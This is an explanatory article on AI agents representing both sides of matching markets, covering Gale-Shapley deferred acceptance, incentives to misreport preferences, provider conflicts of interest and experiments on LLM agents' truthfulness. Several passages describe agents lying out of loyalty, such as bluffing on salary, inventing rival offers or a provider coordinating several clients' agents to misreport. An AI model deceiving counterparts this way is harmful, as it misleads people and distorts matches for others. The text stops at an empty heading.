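# AI agents acting for both sides of a matching market: loyalty, honesty and fairness

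## What does it mean for AI agents to act for both sides of a match?

In a matching market, price alone does not decide who gets what, because each side must also accept the other. Dating, hiring and renting a home are examples. People have long used go-betweens such as matchmakers, recruiters and letting agents in these markets, and companies now sell AI agents for some of the same work. These agents are software built on large language models, and they can search, screen people, write messages and sometimes bargain for their users. Some companies supply an agent to each side. Researchers in this field study what the agents, and the companies behind them, owe to the people they represent and to the people they meet.

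### How a match differs from a purchase

A shop sells a coat to anyone who pays the marked price, and the shopkeeper doesn't mind who wears it. If too many people want the coat, the shop can raise the price until the queue disappears.

A landlord with one flat at $1,800 a month and thirty applicants will usually check references and incomes and pick a tenant rather than rent to the highest bidder, and that tenant may by then have picked a different flat. An employer advertising a job at $90,000 cares who it hires, so it doesn't simply take whoever would work for the least, and applicants care who their boss will be. In dating, money hardly sets the terms. The dating app Bumble required mutual acceptance, so two users could start a conversation only if each had swiped right on the other, as ABC7's *Dating app Bumble is ending swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* (2026) explains.

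This means that an agent in a matching market, unlike a shopping agent, has to get its user chosen as well as choose well for them. Another person decides whether to choose the user, and if the agent exaggerates, that person may turn down someone better as a result.

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterpart is the person on the other side of the match, whom the agent does not represent. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent.

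### The $20,000 between two people

Price still matters in hiring and renting, even after two parties have more or less decided they want each other. Each party has what economists call a reservation price, the worst price it would accept.

Suppose an employer would pay a candidate up to $120,000, and the candidate would accept $100,000 or more. Any salary between those figures leaves both better off than no deal. At a salary of *w*, the employer gains $120,000 − *w* and the candidate gains *w* − $100,000. The two gains add up to $20,000 whatever *w* is, so bargaining over the salary only moves money from one to the other.

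Suppose the candidate's agent learns the employer's limit. It can ask for $119,000 and hold firm, because the employer would still rather pay that than lose the hire. The candidate then gets $19,000 of the gain and the employer gets $1,000. If the employer's agent learns the candidate's limit instead, it can offer $101,000 and the split reverses. Whichever side learns the other's limit while keeping its own hidden can take most of the $20,000.

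Keeping quiet about everything can also prevent a deal that would suit both sides. If the candidate's agent hides the candidate's real minimum by bluffing that they won't accept less than $125,000, the employer may believe it and leave.

The same goes for facts other than salary. The platform analyst Sangeet Paul Choudary argues that two agents could discover matches that neither a résumé nor a job description would reveal. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) imagines a candidate's agent that knows its principal would take a lower title in exchange for a wider role, and an employer's agent that knows whether the employer could pay more for an exceptional candidate. Both facts would help the two sides find each other, but they are also what a hard bargainer would want to know about the other side. So an agent can't neatly divide its principal's information into facts to share and facts to hide.

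### Four arrangements

What an agent should do with such information depends largely on who else the agent or its provider is working for. Loyalty here means putting the principal's interests first. Honesty means not deceiving people, including the counterpart. Fairness concerns how gains and opportunities are distributed among everyone the match affects, including applicants who never get an interview. These demands conflict at different points under different arrangements, as the salary example shows.

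1. Separate agents from separate providers. The candidate's agent comes from one company and the employer's from another. Each can be wholly loyal, so the conflict is between loyalty and honesty towards the counterpart (an invented rival offer of $115,000 might serve the candidate very well), while fairness depends on who has the better agent.
2. Two agents from one provider. A single company runs one agent for the candidate and another for the employer. Each agent may follow its own principal's instructions faithfully, and yet the company has two clients who want opposite things from the $20,000, and perhaps a fee that only one of them pays.
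3. One agent serving both people. A single system takes instructions from both parties and holds both figures. It cannot be fully loyal to either over the salary, because each dollar it wins for one principal comes from the other, and a frank answer to "how high would they go?" betrays the employer.
4. A neutral matchmaker that represents nobody. The system introduces people, or suggests a salary, without having promised to take anyone's side. Loyalty drops out, which leaves fairness in deciding who meets whom, and honesty with both people about the fact that neither of them has an advocate.

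These categories are less distinct than they look in the list. Two agents from one provider that share a memory are, for practical purposes, one agent serving both people, even if the company gives them different names and avatars. They are separate only if nothing the employer confided can reach the system that advises the candidate, and the candidate can't tell from a chat window whether that is so.

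A neutral matchmaker may hold the same confidences as an agent serving both people, but the service has promised something different. A user who spends fifteen minutes telling a friendly voice about a divorce could easily come away believing it is on their side, and may hear nothing in the conversation that corrects this belief.

In a simpler case, only one party has an agent. Choudary thinks most agents today work this way, representing one actor and dealing with catalogues, websites and forms on the other side. Loyalty and honesty conflict just as they do when the parties have separate agents from separate providers, except that the other party has to spot a bluff without an agent's help.

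### What people were using in late 2026

Company announcements use the word "agent" loosely, which can blur the difference between tools that draft text for a person to send and systems that contact people or take other steps without anyone checking each one first.

People who use chatbots for dating most often ask them to write messages to possible matches and interpret the replies, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press report from June. They use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the dating app Hinge also offers conversation starters. The user still decides what to send, and the chatbot never deals with the other person, but its use still raises a question of honesty. A 22-year-old student told the reporter that she would not reply to someone she knew was sending AI-written messages,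 while a 27-year-old business owner would much rather get an AI-written farewell than silence.

Job seekers have similar tools. LinkedIn's Premium Apply Assistant pre-fills applications and can add a cover letter for suitable roles (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*).

#### Dating services

The AI matchmakers go further, because they choose whom to introduce. One that already works is Known. A San Francisco user, Marie Lansley, talked to its AI voice for roughly 15 minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later the app sent her a match with a written summary of why the two might suit each other, and asked US$15 for them to meet. She was not keen on paying, and the man was not her type, according to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). (One user's experience says little about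 how good the matches are in general.)

Bumble's matchmaker, Bee, follows a similar plan. It interviews users privately about their values and intentions. When it rates two people as compatible, it notifies both with a summary of the reasons. They then decide whether to talk and meet. The Next Web (2026) reported that Bee was still in internal testing when Bumble presented it in March 2026. In May, Bumble announced plans to replace the swipe with AI matchmaking, but the announcement does not prove that a working service exists.

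Overtone, from Hinge's founder Justin McLeod, was further from release. In August 2026 it had a waiting list, $18 million in seed funding and a plan to launch in "select locations" later that year, according to *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (Fullerton, 2026). Its backers include Match Group, which owns Hinge.

Known and Bee, as these reports describe them, look most like neutral matchmakers, because neither bargains for a user or argues a user's case to the other person. But Bumble's chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, described Bee to investors as a personal matchmaker, and people may well take "personal" to mean that Bee represents them.

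#### Recruiting services

Two agents from one provider are easiest to find in hiring. The London start-up Jack & Jill runs an agent named Jack for job seekers and one named Jill for employers. Jack interviews job seekers for 20 minutes about their experience and ambitions, and can coach them for interviews elsewhere. Jill builds a profile of the role and looks for people who fit it. By October 2025, six months in, 49,000 candidates had spoken to Jack, and Jill had handled early recruitment for hundreds of companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jack & Jill raises $20M to fix job hunting with conversational AI* (2025). Only the employers pay, though the chief executive, Matthew Wilson, spoke of giving everybody "an agent that works for them".

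The job site Indeed has its own pair of agents. It describes Career Scout as a personalised career coach for job seekers, and Talent Scout as a hiring agent that works like a member of the employer's team. Indeed's case for them is that both sides have good reason to be frustrated. Almost 75% of job seekers never hear back after applying, so they apply to more and more jobs, which makes more work for everybody.

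Indeed has also tried letting an agent act without supervision. Its Apply For Me tool had a mode that submitted applications automatically, while a separate product, Sourcing Assistant, continuously looked for candidates and contacted them for employers. Choudary reports that Indeed temporarily paused the automatic mode after feedback from employers. From this account, the tool appears to have been doing what job seekers wanted, and the objection came from employers.

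#### General personal agents

The most capable products available to ordinary people were not built for matching. One is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026 with a free tier. It can open a browser, fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). The launch examples, selling a car for more and lowering a bill, involve bargaining over price but little matching.

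OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, later the same month. They can browse, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, down from $100, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI tests such agents on tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

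Still, an agent that can fill out a form and send an email can apply for a flat. Both products can do some tasks on their own, but within limits. Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A separate system called Sentinel decides which actions to allow, block or refer to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people who must approve every small step will start approving by reflex. A Dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and users can set rules that require approval or block particular actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. By these accounts, a flat-hunter using Muse would normally get to check a message to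 a landlord before it was sent, though after many such messages they might approve without reading.

Meta also has an agent for the other side, called Business Agent. Meta said in June 2026 that more than one million businesses were using it to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. The agent can book appointments, qualify leads and close sales, according to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026). Much of a letting office's work is booking viewings and sifting enquiries. If a flat-hunter's Muse wrote to an office that uses Business Agent, Meta's software would be at both ends of the exchange. Neither the flat-hunter nor the landlord would have chosen that arrangement, and either might be unaware of it.

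Meta promises some separation. Each Muse runs on its own cloud computer, which Meta says no one else's agent can reach, and the company does not pass a user's conversations to its advertising systems. But Meta may use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out, and it is exploring ways to earn money from commerce through Muse, as Axios reports. If Meta charged sellers a commission, it would have a financial interest in which deals its users' agents close.

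## How can a matching procedure favour one side, and when does honesty cost a participant?

A provider that runs agents for both sides can favour one side by choosing whose agents make the offers, without leaking secrets or charging a commission. That choice can change who is matched with whom even when everyone's preferences stay the same, and it also affects who could get a better match by lying.

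The classic analysis is *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), first published in 1962. It was motivated partly by a worry about honesty. An applicant who tells a college that it is his third choice may reasonably fear that this will hurt his chances. The colleges, meanwhile, had to guess how many of the applicants they admitted would come.

### Deferred acceptance

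Gale and Shapley's answer was a procedure called deferred acceptance. Everyone ranks the people or organisations they would accept on the other side and leaves out the rest. When workers propose and each firm has one job at a fixed salary (so that nobody bargains over pay), it runs like this:

1. Every worker applies to the firm they like best.
2. Each firm provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. It hasn't hired anybody yet.
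3. Each rejected worker applies to the next firm on their list. A firm that gets a new application compares it with the one it is holding, keeps the better one and rejects the other.
4. When no rejected worker has a firm left to try, each firm hires the applicant it is holding.

The procedure has to stop because no worker applies to the same firm twice. With *n* workers and *n* firms, it takes at most *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds, so ten workers and ten firms need at most 82.

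The result is a stable matching, meaning that no worker and firm would both rather have each other than the match they got. If a worker prefers another firm to the one that hired them, they must already have applied there, because workers go down their lists in order, and the firm must have chosen someone it liked better. After that, the firm would only have replaced that person with someone it liked even more, so it prefers the person it hired to this worker.

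An unstable matching can break down once two participants who prefer each other to their assigned matches get in touch. Kojima and Pathak (2009) write in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* that stable procedures have often succeeded in practice, while unstable ones have often failed.

A stable matching is guaranteed to exist only if the market has two separate sides. Gale and Shapley give the example of four boys choosing roommates. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three put the fourth boy last. Whoever rooms with the fourth boy will want to leave, and one of the other two will want to room with him, so no arrangement is stable. A dating service for gay men or lesbians also matches people from a single pool, so its provider can't count on a stable matching existing.

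### Two workers and two firms

Four participants are enough to show how the choice of proposer matters.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Firm X | Firm Y |
| Worker B | Firm Y | Firm X |
| Firm X | Worker B | Worker A |
| Firm Y | Worker A | Worker B |

When workers propose, A applies to X and B applies to Y. Each firm receives only one application and accepts it. Both workers get their first choice, and both firms get their second.

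When firms propose, X makes an offer to B and Y makes an offer to A. Each worker has only one offer, so both firms get their first choice and both workers get their second. Both matchings are stable because, in each, everyone on one side has their first choice and no reason to switch.

More generally, Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance gives every proposer the best partner they could have in any stable matching. The proof is by contradiction. If workers propose and a firm ever rejects a worker it could have had in some stable matching, there must be a first such rejection. The firm must have rejected that worker for a rival it prefers, and because no earlier rejection was of this kind, the rival must prefer this firm to any other they could get in a stable matching. But then, in the matching that pairs the firm with the rejected worker, the firm and the rival would rather have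 each other. That matching is therefore not stable, so no such rejection can happen.

The stable matching that is best for every proposer is also the worst stable matching for everyone on the receiving side, as Immorlica and Mahdian explain in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*.

### A lie that pays

Now suppose that workers propose and firm X lies. It reports that it would not accept A at all.

A applies to X, and X turns A down. A then applies to Y, which is holding B but prefers A, so Y keeps A and rejects B. B applies to X, and X takes B. Both firms now have their first choice, and both workers have their second. X told the truth about its first choice, and Y benefited without lying.

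The lie works only because Y prefers A to B. If Y preferred B, it would turn A away, A would have nowhere left to apply, and X's job would stay unfilled. So X needs to know something about Y's preferences before it can lie safely, and a provider that holds all four rankings would have that information.

It's natural to hope that a cleverer procedure would remove the temptation. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable procedure can. The four participants are enough to show the idea. If everyone is honest, only two matchings are stable, the one that workers prefer and the one that firms prefer, and a stable procedure has to pick one of them. If it picks the workers' matching, X can call A unacceptable, which leaves the firms' matching as the only one that is stable according to the reports. If it picks the firms' matching, A can call Y unacceptable, and the workers'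 matching becomes the only stable one. Somebody can gain by lying in either case. (Roth's own proof uses three participants on each side, and lies that reorder a list rather than shorten it.)

Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. No stable procedure is strategy-proof for both sides, but deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposers, as proved by Roth and by Dubins and Freedman (1981) in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*. When workers propose, a worker loses nothing by applying first to a firm that will probably reject them, because firms further down the worker's list hold applicants only provisionally and will drop them for someone they prefer.

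That protection disappears if firms hire permanently in each round, as in the Boston mechanism, which Kojima and Pathak describe. Suppose a worker's favourite firm rejects them, and by the time they apply to their second choice, it has already hired someone it liked less. The worker would have got that job by claiming it was their first choice. Under this procedure, workers have a reason to lie but firms don't. Job seekers are in much the same position when an employer fills a job with the first good applicant.

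When workers propose under deferred acceptance, an agent loyal to worker A can simply report what A wants, but an agent loyal to firm X has a reason to lie. An instruction to get X the best possible hire therefore conflicts here with an instruction to be honest. The agent may still tell the truth. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found language-model agents more truthful than human subjects in comparable tests.

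### Employers with several jobs and providers with several clients

Roth showed that when each participant has one place to fill, those on the receiving side never gain by misstating their first choice, so any gain from lying must come from misreporting their lower choices.

Employers with several vacancies have more room to gain by misreporting their preferences. Roth (1985) proved in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* that no stable procedure makes honesty the best policy for a college that admits several students, even if the colleges propose.

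Kojima and Pathak give an example that applies directly to hiring. Five candidates propose to two employers, one with three jobs and the other with one. If everyone is honest, the larger employer gets its second, third and fourth choices, and its favourite candidate goes to the smaller employer. If the larger employer instead pretends that its third choice is unacceptable, that candidate applies to the smaller employer and displaces the favourite, who then applies to the larger one. The larger employer ends up with its first, second and fourth choices.

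An employer can also understate how many people it wants. A New York City schools official said in 2004 that a school about to take 100 new pupils might have declared only 40 places and filled the other 60 outside the process. This happened under the city's old procedure, which wasn't stable, but Kojima and Pathak show that understating places can benefit a school under deferred acceptance too.

Proposers can gain as well if they coordinate. Roth gives an example with three people on each side in which one proposer lies, still gets the same partner, and makes the other two proposers better off. An honest worker who applies for a popular job with no real hope of getting it can set off a string of rejections that hurts other workers. If that worker goes straight to the job they will end up with, the others keep better jobs. The firms that hire those others do worse, because under honest reports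 each had rejected the worker it now hires for someone it preferred.

A provider running all three workers' agents could arrange this without hurting any of its own clients. The theorem that a proposer can't gain by lying covers only one person's lie at a time, so it doesn't rule this out.

### How often would lying pay?

The example is convenient, but a market of four participants with neatly crossed preferences is unusual. When every firm has one job, a participant can gain by lying only if they have more than one stable partner, meaning that different stable matchings pair them with different partners. All four participants in the example have two stable partners.

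In 2005, Immorlica and Mahdian studied how common this is in a large market. Their model has *n* men and *n* women. Each woman ranks all the men, in any order, and each man lists only *k* women, drawn at random, with popular women more likely to be drawn. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, the share of women with more than one stable partner shrinks towards zero.

If all the women are equally popular, the expected number with more than one stable partner is at most *e*^(*k*+1) + *k*². For lists of three, this limit is about 64 however many people take part, so in a market with 10,000 women fewer than 1% could expect to gain. But the limit rises very quickly as the lists get longer. For lists of 15, about the usual length among American doctors applying for hospital training posts, it is nearly nine million, which is too high to be useful in a market with about 20,000 posts.

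Real applications provide better evidence about that market. Immorlica and Mahdian cite an analysis of the 1996 match that found only 21 of 24,749 applicants could have changed their result by lying, assuming their submitted lists were honest. Analysts also found that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 to 4,000 hospital programmes could have gained by shortening their lists or understating how many places they had.

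Kojima and Pathak extended the theory to employers with several jobs and explained why lying stops helping employers as the market grows. When employer X falsely rejects candidate A, A applies elsewhere and may displace someone, who then applies elsewhere too. X gains only if this chain brings it a better candidate. In a large market with short preference lists, many jobs are empty, so the chain usually ends at one of those. Their standard is fairly strict, because it counts an employer as able to gain even if it would need to know everyone's preferences to do so.

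Very popular employers are an exception. Kojima and Pathak show this by placing the four-participant example inside a market of any size. Two famous colleges each have a one-in-three chance of coming up whenever a student draws a name for their list. The probability that two particular students have the crossed preferences is then 1/36, whether the market has ten colleges or ten million. One of the famous colleges therefore still has a chance to gain by lying, even though almost no other college does. The example also disproves two of Immorlica and Mahdian's corollaries, including their claim that honesty by everyone is nearly an equilibrium in any large market of this kind. Kojima and Pathak show that the claim does hold if enough reasonably popular places stay open to take in the people displaced by a lie.

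These results are more reassuring about the average employer than about a famous one that everybody applies to. The results also depend on short lists. Kojima and Pathak suggest that lists are short partly because interviews take time and money, and they note that the result fails if students consider every college acceptable. AI agents that make applying and interviewing quicker and cheaper could lengthen people's lists and so bring back some of the reason to lie.

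### When one side is larger

The number of participants on each side matters too. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) reports simulations of markets in which everyone ranks everyone on the other side in a random order. The table gives the average position of a man's partner on his own list, where 1 is his favourite. Each row averages 1,000 simulated markets.

| Men | Women | Men propose | Women propose | Men with more than one stable partner |
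|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.4 | 137.3 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 136.2 | 155.1 | 12.3% |

With equal numbers of men and women, a man gets roughly his 7th choice if men propose and his 137th if women do. Adding one woman nearly removes this difference. Men then get about their 7th choice whichever side proposes and, by Ashlagi and colleagues' formula, women get about their 145th. Men do about as well as they would if they took turns picking the woman they liked most from those remaining, regardless of the women's preferences.

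One extra woman in a market can make a large difference to how well the men do. The same woman stays single in every stable matching, and a matching is stable only if no man prefers her to his own partner. Matchings that pair many men with women low on their lists are therefore usually unstable, so men do well in the stable ones. A bigger imbalance helps the smaller side further. With 5% more women than men, men get about their third choice on average.

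In such a market, a provider should pay more attention to how many people it admits on each side than to which side proposes. Signing up slightly more job seekers than there are jobs already gives employers most of the advantage.

Ashlagi and colleagues' model assumes that people's tastes are unrelated. If all the men agree about which women are most attractive, they can't all get someone near the top of their lists, and the shorter side's advantage fades. *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020) finds that, with a small imbalance, the advantage appears only if people consider enough potential partners, on the order of (log *n*)², or about 48 for *n* = 1,000. The paper argues that the vast majority of real markets are too sparsely connected to show the effect. A job seeker with a list of 15 employers, or a dating-app user who seriously considers a dozen people, is probably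 in such a market.

### The people who stay unmatched

Anyone left unmatched in one stable matching is unmatched in all of them, so it makes no difference to them which side proposes.

It follows from the results above that every stable matching leaves out the same workers and firms. When workers propose, every worker does at least as well as in any other stable matching, so any worker who has a job in some stable matching has one in this matching. Firms do at their worst in this matching, so any firm that fills its job here fills it in every stable matching. Moving to another stable matching therefore cannot give an unemployed worker a job or leave a filled job empty. With one worker to a job, the number of employed workers always equals the number of filled jobs, so neither number can change, which means no worker loses a job and no empty job is filled.

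Roth's *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (1986) extended the result to hospitals that train several doctors. A rural hospital that can't fill its posts under one stable procedure can't fill them under any other, and it gets the same doctors under each.

So a provider can't help unmatched people by switching from one stable procedure to another. It could instead bring in more employers, persuade existing ones to consider people they had ruled out, or give up stability. Suppose worker A prefers X to Y, worker B will accept only X, X prefers A to B, and Y will take A. The only stable matching puts A at X and leaves B and Y unmatched. Sending A to Y and B to X would place everyone, but it would be unstable because A and X would prefer each other.

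Somebody would have to stop A and X from pairing up. Roth mentions that American colleges did something like this with high-school athletes, who signed letters of intent that effectively barred them from negotiating with other colleges. A dating app or recruiting service usually has no such power. An agent loyal to A would also have good reason to contact X.

### Which matching is fair?

Stability alone often doesn't determine which matching to choose. Gale and Shapley give an example with three men and three women that applies equally to workers and firms. It has three stable matchings. In one, every worker gets their first choice and every firm gets its third. In another, every firm gets its first choice and every worker gets their third. In the last, everybody gets their second choice.

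Gale and Shapley sought the stable matching that was best for one side. They chose the students' side, on the view that colleges exist for students rather than the other way round, and admitted that this principle was vague. Their choice is a moral judgement, and the mathematics works equally well for finding the stable matching that is best for colleges. A recruiting service paid only by employers has a commercial reason to favour employers instead.

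Honesty is another argument for letting individuals propose. Some participants must be left with a reason to lie, and Roth suggests that it may be better if these are institutions, whose preferences tend to be more regular and easier to check. A college that ranks applicants by grades and exam scores has less room to misrepresent its preferences, and anti-discrimination law already relies on courts being able to examine how it chooses. This seems a good reason to let job seekers propose to employers, but it doesn't help decide who should propose in dating, where both sides are individuals and nobody can check whom a person really prefers.

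A provider might instead prefer a compromise, such as the matching in which everybody gets their second choice. The average rank is the same in all three matchings, so a provider that only maximised average satisfaction by rank would have no reason to prefer one to another. A rule that protects the worst off would choose the compromise, because each of the other two matchings gives three participants their last choice. But ranks are only a rough guide to who is badly off, since one participant may like their third choice almost as much as their first, while another may dread theirs. No version of this rule can help unmatched participants without giving up stability.

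A provider could also give both sides equal chances by tossing a coin to decide which side proposes. In the example with three on each side, everyone then has an even chance of getting their first or last choice. That is as good on average as the compromise, but three participants are certain to get their last choice. In the example with two on each side, no compromise exists, and a coin toss is the obvious way to treat the sides alike.

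Another way to give everyone on one side an equal chance could be to draw lots for the order in which workers choose jobs. Roth describes a procedure in which one side picks in turn, and compares it to the American football draft. Nobody can gain by lying, because each worker takes the best job left and the firms' preferences don't count. But the result may be unstable, and in a matching market the firms also have to accept the match.

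The side that proposes gets its best stable match and can report its preferences truthfully without ending up worse off than if it had lied. Under procedures that look fairer, neither side has that guarantee. Suppose a procedure always picks the compromise in the example with three on each side. A worker can then get their favourite firm by listing only that firm. The matching that favours workers is still stable and gives that worker a job, so every stable matching must give them a job, and their favourite is the only one they have said they will accept. A firm can do the same.

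The coin toss also gives both sides a reason to lie. Suppose that in the first example, A's agent and X's agent both lie out of loyalty. A's agent reports that A will accept only X, which would help A if firms won the toss. X's agent reports that X will accept only B, which would help X if workers won. B and Y are honest, and they are matched with each other whichever way the coin lands. A and X are both left unmatched, although each would have accepted the other.

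## Do AI agents find good matches for the people they represent?

Deferred acceptance needs a ranked list from everyone who takes part, and hardly anyone could write one for a whole job market. A job seeker facing 2,000 vacancies would have to read and rank them all. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) think this effort has kept such procedures out of many markets that could use them. Platforms such as Upwork and Tinder recommend people or jobs instead, and tend to show everyone the same "best" options.

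Shahidi and colleagues hope that AI agents will do the tedious work of searching. A person would describe what they want in ordinary language, and their agent would read every vacancy or profile and produce a list. A platform could then use these lists to match everyone at once. This only helps if the agent understands the person it represents and acts sensibly in the market. Most of the evidence on whether agents can do this comes from simulations.

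### Learning what someone wants

Benjamin Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton tested the idea with real people, in an experiment described in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. People wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their effort levelled off and the quality of their choices became unstable. A language model working from the paragraphs handled long lists much better, because judging one more job takes very little computation.

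The model's advantage was larger in congested markets, presumably because people who miss their first few choices depend on the lower part of their list, which they were too tired to rank carefully.

Strange Loop Canon also ran a simulation of customers looking for contractors. Each customer gave different weights to six qualities in a contractor, and either filled in a form or described their wishes freely. Matches were better when an AI model read the free text than when customers used the form. Strange Loop Canon expected follow-up questions to help most, but most of the gain came from reading what the customer had already written. If that holds for real people, a long interview may add less than it seems to. But the simulated customers had six exact weights for the model to recover, and a person looking for a partner may not have such definite preferences.

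Shahidi and colleagues describe two reasons an agent may find a poor match. People may be unable to say what they want, and the agent may misread what they do say or make something up. Both problems get worse the more things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. By the same reasoning, it is probably easier to represent a landlord than a flat-hunter, so a provider that builds agents for both with equal care may still serve landlords better.

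An agent might also notice preferences that its principal never mentioned. In one of Shahidi and colleagues' examples, a home-buying assistant sees that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and can then ask whether light and green space matter to them. Asking is important because the buyer may simply have been looking in a leafy, expensive area.

An agent's mistakes about its principal's preferences also affect other people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes this point about ordinary markets, where agents that buy the wrong things can make prices a less accurate reflection of what people want. The harm can be more direct in a matching market. If an agent wrongly ranks firm X above firm Y, its principal may take a job at X that someone else wanted.

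### Negotiating or submitting a list

Hoshino and colleagues told each agent exactly what its principal wanted, so their experiment didn't test whether agents can work out what people want. Their markets had five proposers and five receivers, such as job seekers and companies, and every agent could see everyone's preferences. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three descriptions of the market (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran every combination 100 times.

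In some markets the agents negotiated freely. Each round, a proposer could chat with a receiver or formally apply, and the market closed once everyone had a match or after 30 rounds. In one version the software paired agents at random each round, and in another the proposers chose whom to contact. In the centralised markets the agents did not talk to each other. Each proposer submitted a ranked list, and a standard procedure then determined the matches.

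Deferred acceptance gave a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Negotiation with random pairing never did so in more than 60% of trials. Letting proposers choose their contacts helped. Stability reached 99% or 100% in three settings, but most results were below 70%.

The researchers also measured how often the matches were efficient, meaning that no proposer could do better without another proposer doing worse. When proposers picked in a random order, the result was efficient at least 99% of the time in every setting, against at most 46% for negotiation with random pairing. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because picking in turn ignores what the receivers want and is always efficient if everyone picks honestly.

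Still, the same agents with the same information usually did better by submitting a list than by talking. A provider that wants good matches for its users may therefore gain more from running a sound procedure than from making its agents more persuasive. Only a service that has both sides signed up can do this, so a personal agent writing to landlords one at a time has to negotiate.

#### When agents tell the truth

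A centralised matching procedure works as intended only if participants list their true preferences. Hoshino and colleagues compared how often AI agents and human subjects did so under several procedures.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds a worker who caused a firm to reject someone else and was later rejected by that firm anyway. It takes the firm off that worker's list and runs deferred acceptance again, which can get other workers better jobs. However, it also means workers can sometimes get a better job by lying about their preferences.

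In top trading cycles, every worker points to their favourite firm and every firm points to its favourite worker. When they form a closed loop, each worker in it gets the firm they pointed to. Those workers and firms leave, and the rest point again to their favourites among those left. No worker can gain by lying about their preferences, though the result may be unstable.

| Procedure | Strategy-proof for proposers? | Truthful AI agents | Truthful human subjects |
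|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Picking in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another |

The comparison is closest for the two kinds of deferred acceptance, because the researchers reused the instructions from the human experiment and compared results on corresponding sets of preferences. The instructions differed for the other two procedures.

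Proposers can't gain by lying under top trading cycles, so in theory agents should report more honestly there than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where lying can help. GPT-5.2 generally did, but Gemini, surprisingly, was generally more honest under the efficiency-adjusted procedure. The agents may have misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever, but the experiment couldn't show which.

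Agents that lied didn't always benefit. Under the Boston mechanism, where firms hire permanently in each round, lying often got an agent the same partner or a better one. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, it often left the agent worse off, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible. An agent that lies out of loyalty may therefore get a worse match for the person it represents.

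Agents that are honest in one matching market may not be honest in another. Some agents named the matching procedure or its best strategy although their instructions mentioned neither, so their honesty may come partly from having read about well-known procedures in training. A provider that invents its own matching rule can't count on agents having read about it. Agents' behavior also depended on how the market was described. With identical preferences, agents told that they were in a job market were less truthful than those told that they were matching for schools or nurseries, and they produced efficient matchings 60% of the time on average, compared with 67%.

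Only the proposers submitted lists in the experiment's centralised markets, so it did not test whether the receivers, the side that can gain by misreporting under deferred acceptance, would do so.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

Without a central procedure, an agent has to find people to approach and decide when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

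Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. A purchase satisfied the request only if it met every requirement, and the researchers valued a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 if the restaurant was suitable and lost $18 if it lacked the parking they needed.

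When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and work through the results. The leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that ignored the extras and bought from the cheapest place with the right menu.

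Customers did worse when their agents received longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. These findings cast doubt on the hope that agents will help people by considering far more options than people could themselves.

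The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying quickly at 10- to 30-fold, so a business in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from improving what it sells. Even GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which showed the weakest preference for the first offer, chose it 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

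#### Businesses that cheat

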